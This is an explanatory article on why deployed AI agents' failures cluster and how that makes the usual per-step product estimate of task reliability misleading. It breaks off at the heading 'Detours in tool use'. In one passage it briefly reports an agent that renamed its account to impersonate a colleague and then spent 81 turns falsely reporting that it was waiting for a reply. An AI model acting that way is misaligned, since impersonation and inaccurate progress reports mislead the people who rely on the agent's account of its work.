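# Why failures of deployed AI agents are not independent, and what that does to reliability estimates

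## What does multiplying per-action success rates assume?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, such as a database or a payment service, and using the results to choose its next action. Most tasks take many actions, and one mistake can ruin the result, so anyone deploying an agent needs to know how often it will get a whole task right. People often estimate this by raising the success rate for a single action to the power of the number of actions in the task. This works if failures are independent, meaning that one failure doesn't change the odds of another. In practice, agents' failures tend to cluster on particular inputs or tools, during particular periods, or after an earlier mistake.

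To refund a customer, an agent might make 20 tool calls, including ones to look up the customer, find the order, read the returns policy, check the delivery date, work out the amount, instruct the payment service and write a confirmation. Each call is an action (or step), which a reviewer can judge right or wrong. The refund is the task, and each complete attempt at it is a run. Whole-task reliability is the probability that a run ends with the right sum in the right account. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses "reliability" more broadly, for a profile of consistency, robustness, predictability and safety that it keeps separate from the success rate. Multiplying per-action success rates concerns only whole-task reliability. The refund example is realistic, since incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation in benchmark tests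 at Princeton.

Suppose reviewers find 95% of the agent's actions correct. The product estimate for n actions with a per-action success rate p is pⁿ, so for a 20-action run it is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. At a 5% error rate, the expected number of errors in 20 actions is one. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of a faultless run of n independent steps with error rate ε is at most e^(−εn), which is 37% when one error is expected. This is why figures near 37% recur in the literature. For example, a 99% success rate over 100 actions also gives one expected error and an estimate of 37%.

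People draw strong conclusions from this arithmetic. Jacobs, in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, reports systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat's argument that long autonomous workflows are unfeasible because 20 steps at 95% reliability each succeed only 36% of the time, while production systems need upwards of 99.9%. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) assumes 99% success per step and "statistically independent errors", calculates a 0.004% chance of completing 1,000 steps, and concludes that better models alone will not suffice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, compared a 1% error rate over 5,000 steps to compound interest and described the outcome as "random", as Lazzaro (2025) reports in *Some AI agent customers say reality doesn’t match the hype*. Taken literally, the formula gives a much worse result than random, since 0.99⁵⁰⁰⁰ is less than one in a billion trillion.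 Some sources qualify the formula when they use it. O'Reilly's *The Hidden Cost of Agentic Failure* applies it to chains of agents but calls it a simplified model, and tianpan.co's *The 95% Reliability Illusion* gives the same 36% but then concedes that independence is a fiction.

The argument is older than the current interest in agents. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, traces it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who used it to criticize models that write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes it for those models. Findings about tokens don't carry over directly to actions, because a payment to the wrong account ruins a refund, while a clumsy word seldom ruins an essay.

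### The exact rule

There is a version of the multiplication that needs no assumption about independence at all. Out of 1,000 refund runs, say 950 get the first action right. Of those 950, say 931 also get the second one right, which is 98%. Then the share of runs with both actions right is 0.95 × 0.98, or 93.1%, and that is just 931 out of 1,000 again. Carry on in the same way to the twentieth action and the result is the chain rule of probability:

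P(all 20 succeed) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q₂₀

Here q₁ is the success rate of the first action, and each later q is the success rate of that action among runs in which every earlier action succeeded. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, stress that the product of these rates is exactly the probability that every action succeeds, however strongly the outcomes depend on one another. Statisticians usually work with 1 − q, the chance that an action fails given that no earlier action has failed, and call it the hazard.

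The chain rule always allows multiplying per-action success rates, provided they are conditional rates, which count an action only if no error has yet occurred in the run. People usually multiply a pooled rate instead, which is all correct actions divided by all actions, including those the agent took after the run had already gone wrong.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes a run in which an agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of a code repository. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. If a reviewer marks every idle turn as wrong, this run adds more than 80 errors to the pooled count, but under the chain rule it fails only once, at the first wrong action, and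 later actions don't affect the result.

For runs of 20 actions, a pooled per-action success rate of 95% is compatible with anything from 0% to 95% of runs being free of error. Suppose 100 refund runs contain 2,000 actions, of which 100 are wrong. If each run has one error, no run is faultless. If five runs get every action wrong and the rest get none wrong, 95 runs are faultless. Multiplying the pooled rate across 20 actions gives an estimate of about 36% faultless runs in both cases.

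Testers can measure something much closer to a conditional rate by starting each step from the position that would hold if every prior step had been correct. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this for a random subset of steps in the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs. The puzzle makes this easy because researchers can compute every correct position in advance, whereas a tester of refund agents would have to build correct half-finished refunds by hand. Even then, a random sample of half-finished refunds contains awkward requests in their original proportion, while real runs that are still faultless at action 15 contain fewer of them, because many have already gone wrong.

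### What the product estimate adds

Reducing the chain rule to a single pooled rate raised to a power requires assuming that every action must succeed, that every action has the same success rate, and that the outcomes are independent. Miranda lists essentially the same assumptions for tokens. TinyFish, a vendor of agent software, complains that there is no evidence for either the single rate or the independence.

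The requirement that every action succeed is the easiest to doubt, because agents can notice mistakes and put them right. Let the agent in the refund example repair 80% of its errors. Of the 5% of actions that go wrong, only a fifth then do lasting damage, which is 1% of all actions. The effective rate per action is 0.99, and 0.99²⁰ is about 82%. Nothing about the model's first attempts has changed, and yet the estimate has gone from roughly one success in three to four in five. (This treats a repair as free and complete. A repair takes extra calls, which can fail too, and no later call reliably gets money back from a stranger's account.)

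It is unclear whether 80% is realistic. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that injected tool faults. Agents reported the problem 91% of the time when the tool returned an explicit error message and 59% of the time when it returned a plausible but wrong value. If every report led to a repair, the 20-action refund would succeed about 91% of the time with only explicit errors and about 66% of the time with only plausible ones. Both numbers are optimistic, because reports don't always lead to repairs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) proposes that most current agents have limited ability to detect an early error and roll it back, though it offers this as a candidate explanation, not a measured rate. Wang and colleagues also had a language model annotate 95 failed runs from public collections. Something had flagged a deviation in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error's effects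 in any of them. This sample can't give a repair rate, because it leaves out every run that a repair rescued.

Wang and colleagues call the product "only a baseline" and use a small model to show how much reliability depends on recovery. A run is either clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent could still fix) or lost. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of becoming contaminated, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of being lost. With no recovery, the share of runs still clean after 100 steps is 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%, which is the same as the product estimate. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, the share rises to about 60%. The parameters are made up, so the result is not evidence about real agents, but the size of the increase means that a reliability estimate without a repair rate is missing one of its main inputs.

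Multiplying per-action success rates also assumes that the task succeeds if every action is right. Lin and colleagues point out that this depends on what "right" means. An action can achieve its own local goal and still make a later failure inevitable, as when the agent closes a return ticket that the payment service needs open. Alternatively, an action could count as right only if the run can still succeed afterwards. The chain rule then gives whole-task reliability by construction, but nobody can observe during the run whether an action is right in this sense.

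The assumption that all actions have equal success rates is a milder worry. If half the refund actions succeed 99% of the time and half 91%, the average is still 95%, and multiplying the separate rates gives 35% where the product estimate gives 36%. The difference becomes large only when an action is much less reliable than the others. With 19 actions at 99% and one at 19%, the average is still 95%, but the true product is about 16%. Miranda writes that dropping any of the assumptions loosens the exponential curve, but dropping this one alone, with the average held fixed, can only lower the success rate. A simple remedy is to record a rate for each kind of action and multiply those.

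### Independence and its opposite

The remaining assumption is independence, and recording success rates separately for each action type cannot remove it. Two outcomes are independent if learning one doesn't change the probability of the other. If an agent's actions were independent and each was 95% reliable, then after one failed, every other action in that run, including the next one, would still have a 95% chance of success.

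Correlation measures how far two outcomes depart from independence, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is zero for independent outcomes, positive when failures tend to occur together, and negative when one failure makes the other outcome more likely to be a success. Lin and colleagues illustrate the extremes with a fair coin. Suppose an agent takes two steps, which both succeed on heads and both fail on tails. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying the rates gives a quarter, but both steps succeed together half the time (correlation 1). If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, the product is still a quarter, but the steps never both succeed (correlation −1).

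For two actions with the same success rate p and correlation ρ, the chance that both succeed is p² + ρp(1 − p). The first term is the product estimate, and the second is what that estimate leaves out. With p at 95%, the chance rises from 90.25% at zero correlation to 95% at full correlation. The difference is much larger over 20 actions, and positive dependence generally makes the product too low. However, the formula doesn't extend to 20 actions because, as Lin and colleagues note, beyond two steps the correlations between pairs no longer determine the probability that all succeed.

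Intraclass correlation applies the same idea to outcomes sorted into groups, such as all runs on the same customer request or all calls to the same payment service. Also usually written ρ, it is the correlation between two outcomes drawn at random from the same group. It is 0 if outcomes in the same group are no more alike than outcomes in different groups, and 1 if all outcomes within each group are the same. For example, with a 5% failure rate and a ρ of 0.3, once one outcome in a group has failed, another from that group fails with probability 5% + 0.3 × 95%, or about one in three. Without the clustering, it would be one in 20. ρ depends on how the outcomes are grouped, so the same set of runs can have a high ρ by customer request and a ρ near 0 by hour of the day.

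In the refund example, four things could produce such dependence. The input might be awkward, such as an order paid partly by gift card, so that the agent fails on every attempt. Rabanser and colleagues observe that an agent that fails predictably on specific tasks can have the same success rate as one that fails at random. A tool might also cause repeated failures. If the payment service takes amounts in cents and the agent sends euros, every refund that reaches that call goes wrong. Failures might also cluster in time, as when the login system is down for an afternoon. VentureBeat prints a table of pⁿ for business workflows but warns that correlated outages of shared services will dominate unless engineers harden them, which casts doubt on the table's figures. Finally, an error can cause later ones in the same run. If the agent copies the wrong order number at action 3, the lookups, the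 amount and the confirmation will all be for the wrong order.

A copied order number usually harms only its own run. Awkward inputs, faulty tools and outages also correlate the outcomes of otherwise unrelated runs, so they affect what a tester can learn from a batch as well as what happens within each run. A hundred test refunds on the afternoon of the outage provide little more information than one.

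## Does clustering make whole-task success more or less likely than the product says?

Clustering usually makes whole-task success more likely than the product would suggest, provided p is the pooled success rate of the same runs whose reliability is in question. The product can be too high, mostly when p comes from other data, such as short tests.

A success rate alone settles very little. The 100 refund runs with 100 wrong actions between them could include no faultless runs or 95 of them, depending on where the errors fell. Those two figures are the Fréchet bounds, named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet, which hold under any kind of dependence:

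max(0, 1 − n(1 − p)) ≤ P(all n actions succeed) ≤ p

The upper bound holds because every faultless run includes a correct first action, so faultless runs can't be more common than correct first actions. The success rate reaches this bound when all the failures fall in the same few runs. The lower bound is zero because twenty actions that each fail 5% of the time can spoil up to 20 × 5% = 100% of runs. They spoil every run only if no run contains two failures.

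The product estimate is closer to the lower bound than to the upper bound. When a run contains far less than one error on average, the product is close to the worst case. With 20 actions at 99%, the lower bound is 80%, the product is 82% and the upper bound is 99%, so dependence could lower the success rate by at most two percentage points but could raise it by up to 17. With 20 actions at 95%, the lower bound is zero, the product is 36% and the upper bound is 95%, which leaves more room below the product than in the first example, but still less than there is above it.

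### Tasks of unequal difficulty

The simplest kind of clustering occurs when some requests are harder than others. Suppose the agent's actions on any one request succeed independently, each with probability r, but r varies from request to request and averages p. All n actions on a request then succeed with probability rⁿ, and the overall share of faultless runs is the average of rⁿ across requests.

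For two or more actions, the graph of rⁿ bends upwards, so it never dips below a straight line that touches it. The line that touches it at r = p gives

rⁿ ≥ pⁿ + n·pⁿ⁻¹·(r − p)

Now average both sides over all requests. Since r averages p, the last term averages zero, which leaves

average of rⁿ ≥ pⁿ

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if every request has the same r, so any variation in difficulty makes the product estimate too low.

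The gap can be large. Suppose r is 0.999 for the 90% of refund requests that are ordinary and 0.509 for the 10% that are awkward. The pooled rate is 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.509 = 0.95, the same as before. An ordinary request gets through 20 actions without error 98% of the time, and an awkward one almost never does. Overall, about 88% of runs have no errors, compared with the product estimate of 36%. For 100 actions, the figures are 81% and 0.6%.

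The chain rule also gives 88%. The first action succeeds in 95% of runs. Among runs with no errors so far, the success rate is 97.3% for the second action, 98.5% for the third and 99.9% by the tenth, because nearly all the runs with awkward requests have failed by then.

This doesn't help a customer with an awkward request, but it does change what the developer should work on. Awkward requests account for ten percentage points of the 12% failure rate. Making the agent perfect on ordinary requests would raise the success rate by less than two points, so the developer should improve how it handles awkward requests or add a rule that passes them to a person.

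### Associated outcomes

Differences between tasks are only one source of dependence, and the inequality holds for many others. *A Multivariate Notion of Association, with a Reliability Application* (Esary, Proschan and Walkup, 1966) gives a sufficient condition for it, developed while studying systems built from many components. *Association of Random Variables, with Applications* (1967) sets out the general theory.

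Each action scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A run can be judged by any measure based on these scores that never falls when an action changes from wrong to right, such as whether the first three actions were all right or whether at least 15 of the 20 were. The outcomes are *associated* if every pair of such measures has a covariance of zero or more, meaning that runs that do well on one measure don't tend to do badly on the other.

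The result for whole runs follows quickly. Let one measure be "the first action is right" and the other "all the remaining actions are right". Association then gives

P(all n right) ≥ P(first right) × P(all the rest right)

If we split off each remaining action in the same way, we find that the probability of every action succeeding is at least the product of the individual success rates. Independent outcomes also count as associated, and for them the two are equal.

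Esary and colleagues prove association for two kinds of device that resemble agents. The first never works again after it fails, like an agent whose first mistake ruins every later action. The second alternates between working and being broken. In discrete time, the result for the second kind requires that a working device be at least as likely as a broken one to be working at the next step. An agent that is more error-prone just after an error meets this condition. So even when early mistakes cause later ones, the true chance of a faultless run is at least the product of the ordinary success rates for each step. Lin and colleagues reach the same conclusion, and add that the product of an agent's confidences in each step can be wrong for the whole run even if each confidence exactly matches the success rate for that step.

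Positive correlation between pairs of actions guarantees that whole-task success is more likely than the product only when there are just two actions. Suppose two actions succeed independently, each with probability one half, and a third succeeds when exactly one of them does and fails otherwise. Each action then succeeds half the time, so the product is one in eight. Any two of the actions are independent, so all the pairwise correlations are zero, but the three never succeed together.

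Real dependence can also be negative. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a position paper on the environments in which agents operate, mentions fluctuations that compensate for one another, which put whole-run success at or below the product. A refund agent with a fixed time limit might behave like this if spending time on getting the policy right leaves it less time to check the amount. Its errors would then be spread over more runs.

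### Repeated runs of one task

The same inequality applies to repeated runs. Benchmarks often report pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of them does. A business that gets the same request every day cares about pass^k, while someone who can check each result and try again cares about pass@k. If runs were independent and each succeeded with probability s, pass^k would be sᵏ and pass@k would be 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

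Runs may share a prompt template, the state of a cache or the difficulty of the task. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which models an agent's run as a chain of states, includes a theorem about such cases. Let the runs be independent once the shared condition is fixed, with success probability q, and let q vary from one condition to another with average s. Then

pass^k = average of qᵏ ≥ sᵏ

pass@k = 1 − average of (1 − q)ᵏ ≤ 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

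Both lines follow from Jensen's inequality, since qᵏ and (1 − q)ᵏ are both convex. For two or more runs, equality holds only if q is the same under every condition. Otherwise, sharing a condition makes it more likely that all the runs succeed and less likely that at least one does.

In the refund example, 88% of single runs are faultless. If runs were independent, five runs of the same request would all be faultless 53% of the time, and at least one would be faultless 99.998% of the time. The actual figures are 81% and 90%. Four extra attempts raise the chance of getting a faultless run by only two points, because ordinary requests rarely need a retry and retrying hardly ever helps with awkward ones. The theorem also suggests an easy check, since a gap between the measured pass^k and sᵏ (here 28 points) is a sign that runs share something.

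Several proposals for making agents more reliable depend on attempts being independent. *The Six Sigma Agent* has multiple copies of a model vote on each action and assumes that their errors are independent because the copies use different random seeds and sampling temperatures, though it also considers a relaxed version of this assumption. A new seed changes the model's random choices but not the request, so an awkward request is awkward for every copy. At best, different seeds make the attempts independent *given the request*, which is the premise of the theorem.

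The difference is large enough to sink the argument for voting. With independent errors at a rate of 5%, fewer than three of five copies get an action right only 0.12% of the time. In the refund example, the error rate per action is also 5% overall, but it is 49.1% on awkward requests and 0.1% on the others. There, the vote lacks a correct majority 4.8% of the time, so five times the computation has bought almost nothing. (A correct answer could still win with fewer than three votes if the wrong answers all differed, which *The Six Sigma Agent* also assumes to a degree.)

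### The beta-binomial model

Real tasks don't fall neatly into two groups, so to calculate how much clustering matters, we have to specify how success rates vary between tasks. The simplest common choice is the beta distribution, which has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When both parameters are large, nearly all tasks have success rates close to the mean, and when both are well below 1, most tasks have rates near 0 or 1.

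Draw a rate for each task from this distribution, make k independent attempts at that rate, and the number of successes follows a beta-binomial distribution. The intraclass correlation ρ is 1/(α + β + 1). The chance that every attempt succeeds is

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

Each factor is the chance that an attempt succeeds when all earlier attempts have succeeded, so this is the chain rule again, with error-free rates that rise after each success. Replacing α with β in each numerator gives the chance that every attempt fails, and subtracting that from 1 gives pass@k. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses these formulas to derive a curve of retry results from two fitted numbers.

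The attempts can be actions within a run or runs of the same task. The table gives results for both.

| ρ | 20 actions at 95%: all right | 5 runs at 60%: all succeed | 5 runs at 60%: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 8% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 13% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 75% | 24% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 34% | 83% |
| 1 | 95% | 60% | 60% |

Even a small correlation between actions can make a long task much more likely to succeed. With ρ at 0.1, the chance that two actions both succeed rises by only half a point, from 90.25% to about 90.7%, but the chance that 20 actions all succeed rises by 22 points.

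*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* fitted the model to 16 language models, each of which attempted 99 coding problems five times. Both parameters were far below 1 for every language model, which means that each tended to solve a given problem nearly every time or hardly ever. If α and β were both 0.2, for example, ρ would be 0.71. The size of the effect may not carry over from coding problems to long agent runs.

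Testers can also go wrong by averaging the success rate across tasks and plugging it into the independence formula, instead of computing pass^k for each task and then averaging. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026), which studies reasoning models under limits on output length, warns that averaging first can overstate pass@k. A smaller version of the error occurs within each task. If four of five runs succeed, squaring 4/5 gives 64% for pass^2, but only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, which gives 60%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) shows that counting distinct sets of runs gives the right answer on average. Squaring the observed rate is biased upwards, again by Jensen's inequality.

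The beta distribution is convenient but can fit poorly. The two groups of refund requests have a mean of 95% and a ρ of about 0.45. A beta distribution with the same mean and ρ gives 82% for 20 actions, but the true figure is 88%, so the mean and ρ together don't determine the result. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that earlier researchers found the plain beta too inflexible for real success rates and added a third parameter. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead mixes several beta distributions, which can represent separate groups of easy and hard tasks.

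Estimates for long runs need the most caution. With a mean of 95% and ρ at 0.3, the model puts the chance of 1,000 correct actions in a row at about 48%. Each further doubling of the length lowers that chance by only about 8% of its value, so it falls as a power of the length. The 48% is not a sound basis for planning, because it depends on an assumption about how many tasks have success rates extremely close to 1, which a test with short runs can hardly check. But the model does refute a general claim in another paper. *Grounded Scaling* holds that in any environment with no perfectly reliable part, success falls to zero exponentially, whatever the correlation between steps. Under the model's beta distribution, no task is perfectly reliable, yet success falls to zero far more slowly than exponentially.

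### Errors that breed further errors

The clustering discussed so far comes mostly from differences between tasks. Clustering within a run causes the most confusion, because it seems obvious that an agent that makes more errors after a first mistake must succeed less often than the product suggests.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance of error on each action until its first error. About 67% of its 20-action runs (0.98²⁰) will then have no errors. If the agent gets half of its remaining actions wrong after the first error, the share of runs without errors is still about 67%, because the extra errors occur only in runs that already contain one.

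The pooled success rate, which also counts the actions after the first error, drops to about 90%. The product estimate from that rate is about 12%, but the true figure is 67%. In general, the pooled rate is a weighted average of the rate before any error and the rate after one. If one error makes later errors more likely, the rate after an error is lower, so the pooled rate is below the rate before any error and the product is too low.

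Contagion substantially lowers the success rate when the agent could otherwise have recovered from its errors. If the agent repairs 80% of its errors, only 0.4% of its actions do lasting damage, and about 92% of runs succeed. If confusion halves the repair rate to 40%, about 79% of runs succeed. With no repairs, only the 67% of runs without errors would succeed, and contagion can't reduce that share.

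### When the product is too high

The error-free rate can fall as a run gets longer, because the agent has more text to keep track of and the later actions of a long task may be harder. If a tester measures p on opening actions or short tasks, the product overstates the reliability of long ones. For example, suppose the error-free rate is 99% on the first action and falls by 0.2 percentage points with each later one, reaching 95.2% on the twentieth. The product estimate from the first action is 82%, but the true chance of a faultless run is about 55%. This gap comes from applying the first action's rate to all twenty, not from any correlation between errors.

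Rates from isolated actions don't always err in this direction. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated web services, where each subtask appears both alone and in a chain of up to 20. The models passed 93% of the individual subtasks and 74% of the 20-subtask chains, or 61% counting chains that no model passed. The pass rate on the long chains was 33 points higher than the product of the corresponding subtask rates.

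This is the most direct test of the product estimate here, and the result clearly contradicts independence, but I doubt that clustering explains the whole 33-point gap. A chain is graded on its final answer, its final state and only those earlier results that something later relies on. The agent can botch or skip an unconnected subtask and still pass, and successful runs on the full-length chains made a median of just 14 calls. In addition, 77% of the failing runs reached the correct final state and went wrong only in delivering the answer. Each solo subtask ends with a delivery, so a product of 20 solo rates includes that risk 20 times, while a chain includes it once. If solo runs fail at delivery anywhere near as often as chains do, this alone could account for a good part of the gap.

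Error rates measured on isolated actions work best when the deployed system also keeps its actions isolated. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, which gives each move in its disk puzzle to a separate agent, found that the error rate per move stayed remarkably stable as the number of disks grew. The rate may not stay stable for an agent that carries its whole history from one action to the next.

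### The claim that correlation makes long tasks worse

An agent's success rate after an error doesn't affect its chance of a faultless run. If p is the error-free rate and stays constant, that chance is exactly pⁿ. If p is the pooled rate, the chance is higher than pⁿ. *Compounding Errors in Multi-Step Tasks*, a set of teaching notes from Brain Drip, correctly states that an agent's success rate drops below p on later steps if it misdiagnoses a bug at step 1, but makes the common mistake of concluding that its success on the whole task is therefore worse than pⁿ.

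Error recovery helps because it lets a run succeed despite errors. The notes classify it as a negative correlation that improves on pⁿ, but negative correlation between action outcomes generally makes faultless runs rarer.

Correlated errors can't explain why only 20% of 20-step tasks succeed when 98% of steps are accurate, though the notes attribute the shortfall from the product, 67%, to them. If 98% of the actions in those runs are right, there are 0.4 errors per run on average, so by the Fréchet bounds at least 60% of the runs must be faultless under *any* correlation. A tester who saw these numbers should suspect that the 98% came from other, easier actions, or that tasks were failing even though every step had passed review.

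Whole-task success can be less likely than the product implies when p comes from short tasks or isolated actions and the agent makes errors more often in long runs. The same can happen when p already counts repaired errors as successes, if the agent repairs errors less well in the middle of a long run than it did in the test. In both cases the product is too high because p doesn't describe the long run. A positive correlation between errors is not enough to show that the product will be too high.

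Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, predict a model's success on longer tasks by raising its success rate on short tasks to a power. They find that some models do worse than predicted and interpret this as a sign of positively correlated errors. But the long tasks in their benchmark are different tasks from the short ones, and if each action in them is somewhat harder, success would fall below the prediction even if errors were independent.

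## Does one error in a run make the next more likely?

Khanal and colleagues infer from success rates on tasks of different lengths that one error makes the next more likely. Researchers have tested this more directly by deliberately inserting errors, and found the effect in language models that answer straight away, but so far not in reasoning models, which write out their working first. For agents that use real tools, the evidence is only correlational. All of this evidence comes from laboratory tasks and benchmarks, not deployment logs.

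To find out whether one error makes the next more likely, a researcher has to put an error into a run that was going well and see whether more errors follow. Counting errors in ordinary runs isn't enough. If a refund agent that gets action 3 wrong also tends to get action 7 wrong, the first error may have caused the second, or a difficult request may have caused both.

### Errors planted in a running total

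*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On every turn it gets one of the words, looks up the number and reports the new running total. A turn counts as correct if the model changed its own previous total by the right amount. Without that rule, a single mistake would make nearly every later total wrong, and one error would seem to make others more likely even if the model made no further mistakes.

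The main tests used two families of open models, Qwen3 and Gemma3, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The success rate per turn fell as the runs went on, though even a constant rate of about 95.5% would have led to a mistake in about half of the runs.

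The fall in accuracy could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With no errors in the history, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, even though the number of turns stayed the same. They call this second effect self-conditioning. They hypothesize that because models are trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text, a history full of wrong sums makes another wrong sum more likely.

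Even models with over 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model) lost accuracy as the share of planted errors in their history rose, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors.

With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Asking a model to think step by step did not have this effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the reasoning models to get the task right instead of continuing the text, or that deleting the reasoning from earlier turns may help. They also read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers.

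That last observation makes it doubtful that the result carries over to agents. In the running-total task, every word the model has received is still in the conversation, so it can work out the total without its earlier answers. But a refund agent that has already sent a payment request can't ignore what it did.

The result for reasoning models also rests on a single model family. Sinha and colleagues tested GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro only on how many additions each could do within one turn. At 80% accuracy, GPT-5 did 2,176 and the others did between 120 and 432. Those figures show how much longer a stronger model can keep going, but they don't measure how it responds to its own mistakes.

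*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) seems to contradict the finding on reasoning models. It scores each part of a long answer and concludes that reasoning models, like other models, lack resilience to earlier mistakes. The more of the earlier parts a model got right, the more likely it was to get the next one right. This link was weaker in code and stronger in one kind of matrix product. But the errors were the models' own, not planted ones, and a problem that is hard throughout would produce the same link, so both findings can be true.

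Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in annotated failures from three agent benchmarks, searching for descriptions of an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. About 20% of failures resembled this in GAIA, which sets questions for a general assistant, 33% in WebShop, a simulated shop, and 48% in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. They point out that judging whether a single step was correct is subjective in such tasks. The sample also contains only failed runs, so we can't tell from it how often agents made similar mistakes and still succeeded.

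### Errors that the model carries forward

One error can also lead to another without making the model worse at its work. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) ran Qwen3-8B without reasoning on a ledger of 400 records, sent one per message. For each record, the model had to state how many records it had processed so far, copy a code, add two integers and flag any code it had seen before. Serval scored each part separately.

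In 20 ordinary runs, the count was never wrong. Serval then altered a line the model had written at about step 100 so that it showed a count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model carried the extra 10 forward and never returned to the true count.

The model was still adding one for each record, so it made no further mistakes under the scoring rule of Sinha and colleagues, even though every later line differed from the true count. Lookups that follow a wrongly copied order number can likewise be scored as correct or wrong. Reviewers need to decide in advance whether to mark such actions as errors, because the pooled success rate depends heavily on the choice.

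In Serval's other experiments, a block of irrelevant text before each message made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, and the model rarely recovered. On one of the two machines, 5,072 of the 8,000 counts were wrong, a pooled success rate of 37%. If each step succeeded independently at that rate, the chance of getting through 100 steps without a wrong count would be practically zero. Yet more than half of the runs did so, and the median first error came at step 114.

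Useful text also caused errors. When Serval listed the codes already seen, the model made fewer mistakes in spotting duplicates but lost count in all 20 runs, typically by step 18. Many agents use software that puts retrieved documents or notes before each message. A developer who checks only whether the added text helps with its intended purpose could miss errors it causes elsewhere in the task.

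The wrong counts don't seem to have made the rest of the model's work worse. It got the code or the sum wrong in 0.58% of cases with the irrelevant text and 0.77% without it. But the uncertainty is wide, and on the second machine the data are compatible with an increase of up to 62%.

### Error rates that rise with length

Errors can become more common during a task even if none of them causes another. In *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) gave five models without tools (Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash) repetitive tasks of varying length, such as moving every letter of a string one place along the alphabet or adding two long integers. If each step had the same independent chance of error at every length, the share of perfect answers would fall exponentially as tasks grew. It fell faster than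 that for all 19 combinations of model and task, staying near 100% at first and then dropping sharply at between 7 and 344 steps.

Hou and colleagues describe the share of perfect answers of length N by

exp(−β₀ · N · α^(N−1))

Here β₀ is a basic error rate, and α is 1 if task length doesn't affect the error rate. The fitted values of α range from 1.003 to 1.10, so adding one step to a task raises the error rate of every step by 0.3% to 10% of its value.

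They conclude that earlier steps affect the error rate of later ones, but their data can't show this because they counted only answers that were entirely correct. An error can make later errors more likely only in an answer that is already wrong, so this effect can't change the share of entirely correct answers (unless a model makes and corrects an error in its hidden reasoning). That share can fall faster with length than a constant error rate predicts, even when errors don't affect each other. Suppose a model gets 1% of letters wrong in strings of 100 and 2% in strings of 200, with each error independent of the others. It would get 37% of the short strings entirely right but only 2% of the long ones, compared with 13% if the error rate had stayed at 1%.

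Some of the errors in this experiment did cluster. The models answered ten problems in each reply, and those ten tended to be right or wrong together. This increased the variance of the measured success rates by a factor of up to 5.9 in the hardest task, multiplying strings of quantum operators. One wrong answer may have led to the next, or the model may have handled the whole reply badly from the start.

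Serval has more direct evidence that error rates can rise without an earlier error. The rate of mistakes in spotting duplicate codes rose from 0.19% per step in the first half of the ledger to 1.1% in the second. When Serval counted only steps before the first error of any kind, the rate still rose, from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, and the result was similar on a second machine. These error counts are small, and the ledger's design accounts for part of the rise, since a code can't reappear after 300 steps until the run is at least that long.

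A language model's attention mechanism makes small inaccuracies as it weighs the earlier pieces of text against one another. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that these inaccuracies add up as a task gets more complex, and that the model produces a wrong token once the total crosses a threshold. A formula with two parameters, one for this noise and one for the number of plausible wrong tokens, matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of tasks, with some deviations. If this account is correct, longer tasks would fail more often even if every earlier token had been right.

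### Detours in tool use

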